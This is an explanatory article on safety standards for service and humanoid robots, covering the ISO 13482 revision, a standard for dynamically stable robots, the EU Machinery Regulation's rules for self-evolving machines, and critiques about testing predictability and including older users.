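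ISO's August 2024 draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends the standard to professional as well as personal service robots. It drops the clauses on robots that carry people, gives wearable robots their own chapter, and adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and lifts. It excludes cleaning robots and lawn mowers that other standards cover, so it would not apply to most of the robots now in homes. The draft's scope statement mentions only human safety, whereas the 2014 edition also covers pets and property where appropriate.

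ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. Publication by December 2026 is unconfirmed, and the 2014 edition remains current until the new one is published.

### Standards for robots that balance

ISO is also working on ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a standard for robots that can fall over when they lose power. It won't cover homes. As of June 2026, it was a committee draft limited to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For household robots, it refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has clauses on instability while a robot is travelling, carrying loads or colliding with something, but it has to cover every kind of service robot.

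Even in a factory, engineers can't yet certify the whole process of stopping a humanoid. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a safety system built around a humanoid's workspace from conventional parts, including an emergency stop and a light curtain, which detects anyone who crosses its beams. The researchers could assess this external system with established methods, but they could not certify how the robot itself would react to a stop, because cutting the power to a walking robot makes it fall.

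Some safety components can meet the highest safety levels in common use for machinery, which allow less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Demonstrating this by trials alone would take 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years, without a dangerous failure. Engineers instead calculate it from the known failure rates of components, and duplicate circuits so that one fault can't disable the robot's stop function. They can't do the same calculation for a learned policy because a neural network's parameters have no known failure rates, which is a good reason to keep the most important safety functions separate from the policy.

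The IEEE study group on humanoids has proposed how standards bodies could divide the remaining work. Prather and Keller suggest that ASTM, an American standards organisation, lead on test methods, IEEE on performance metrics and ISO on safety thresholds. In a balance test, for example, ASTM might specify how hard to push the robot, IEEE how to score its recovery, and ISO the lowest acceptable score. All three would share a classification of humanoids, so that a manufacturer could tell which standards apply to its robot. The group warns that separate efforts could produce conflicting requirements.

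The group considers stability the most urgent problem, but it also discusses unpredictable behaviour and the risk that a lifelike body encourages people to trust a robot too much. Prather argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that standards must guide behaviour as well as hardware. Predictability will be harder to test than balance. Testers can push every robot with the same force, but a test of predictability depends on people, who differ from each other and learn with experience.

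Some countries aren't waiting for international standards. South Korea's robot industry institute has started drafting safety and performance guidelines for humanoids as the government expands pilot deployments (김, 2026, *휴머노이드 가이드라인 마련 착수…내년 시범보급 등 확산 대응*). The institute is also working with LG on ways to evaluate humanoids' safety and usability, and LG is seeking a pilot safety certification for its robot CLOiD (진, 2026, *LG전자-로봇산업진흥원, 휴머노이드 안전·품질 표준화 협력*).

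### The EU's Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, some requirements for robots that learn will soon be law. Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery applies from January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, considers its coverage of robot autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour" a central feature. For machines designed to behave in this way with varying levels of autonomy, the main requirements are these:

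- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that it can foresee arising as the machine's behaviour evolves.
- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- The machine must be able to record data about safety-related decisions made by its software, and the data must be kept for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
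- Where relevant, the machine must respond to people appropriately and tell its operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why.

The last requirement comes close to making predictability a legal duty. However, the regulation defines operators as people who install, use, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine, so the duty to explain doesn't extend to a dinner guest. The limit on tasks may not restrict a home robot much either, because a maker could define the task as "household chores" and the space as "the home".

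An independent body must assess a machine if a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs one of its safety functions, such as detecting people to trigger a stop. A robot with a learned policy but a conventional safety system might not need this assessment. It is also debatable whether a neural network that stops learning before the robot is sold counts as self-evolving.

The regulation may not apply to some home robots, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover. A robot vacuum cleaner probably falls under that exclusion, but it is less clear whether a humanoid that washes dishes and helps someone out of a chair does. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex that relates its clauses to the regulation, so the drafters evidently expected the regulation to cover at least some service robots.

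### Lee's criticism of the ISO revision

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision of ISO 13482 leaves the hardest problem unsolved. In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*, a May 2026 interview in IEEE Spectrum, Lee argues that safety isn't a fixed property of a machine, because a robot changes what a person does, which changes what the robot senses and does next.

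A person may fall even when a robot obeys every limit on speed and distance. For example, a robot slows down for a man with a walking frame. He takes this as an invitation to go first and steps forward, so the robot stops. Unsure, he stops too, and then both set off at once.

Lee says that ISO 13482 and related guidance recognise hazards such as unpredictability and wrong decisions, but lack binding criteria, test methods and enforcement for hazards that arise between people and robots. Lee also asks whose gait and whose idea of acceptable risk will set the baseline, and argues that the working groups don't systematically include older adults, who are often the intended users.

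The complaint about test methods is partly overstated. In the 2024 draft, the clauses on autonomous decisions and on people's awareness of robots each have a part on verification and validation. But together they take up only about two pages, compared with eight for robot motion, which leaves little room for detailed tests. The complaint about enforcement is better directed at governments, since ISO can't fine anyone. European law can give a voluntary standard more force, because a product that meets an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

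Lee's point about representation seems right. The draft warns that data in some of the older standards it cites may not suit elderly people and children. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* reports that the leaders of the American delegation for ISO 25785-1 include people from the humanoid makers Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics. Their expertise is essential, but they have less reason than a frail user to insist on a wide safety margin.

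There is a good case for standards that set goals and leave the methods to manufacturers. A manufacturer can prevent collisions with better sensors, a lower speed or a softer body, and the best combination will change as the technology does. A standard that prescribes a method too early may choose a bad one, such as requiring a walking humanoid to freeze in place. The limited experience behind the 2014 edition is another reason for caution, and so is the focus of existing research. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to standards.

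If a standard only requires a robot to be "predictable", without saying how to measure that, every manufacturer can claim to meet it. A standard could instead set a measurable goal and a test for it, and leave the design to the manufacturer. For instance, it could require that at least 90% of people who have never seen the robot can tell, two seconds before meeting it in a hallway, which side it will pass on. The robot could show this with lights, speech or the way it moves.

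Such a test would cost little because it needs few people. If 29 people in a row answer correctly, the manufacturer has shown with 95% confidence that at least 90% of people like them would. If one person answers incorrectly, it needs 46 people in total. Most of the cost would be in recruiting the right people, because testing 29 engineering students would show little about how well an 80-year-old with poor eyesight can understand the same robot.
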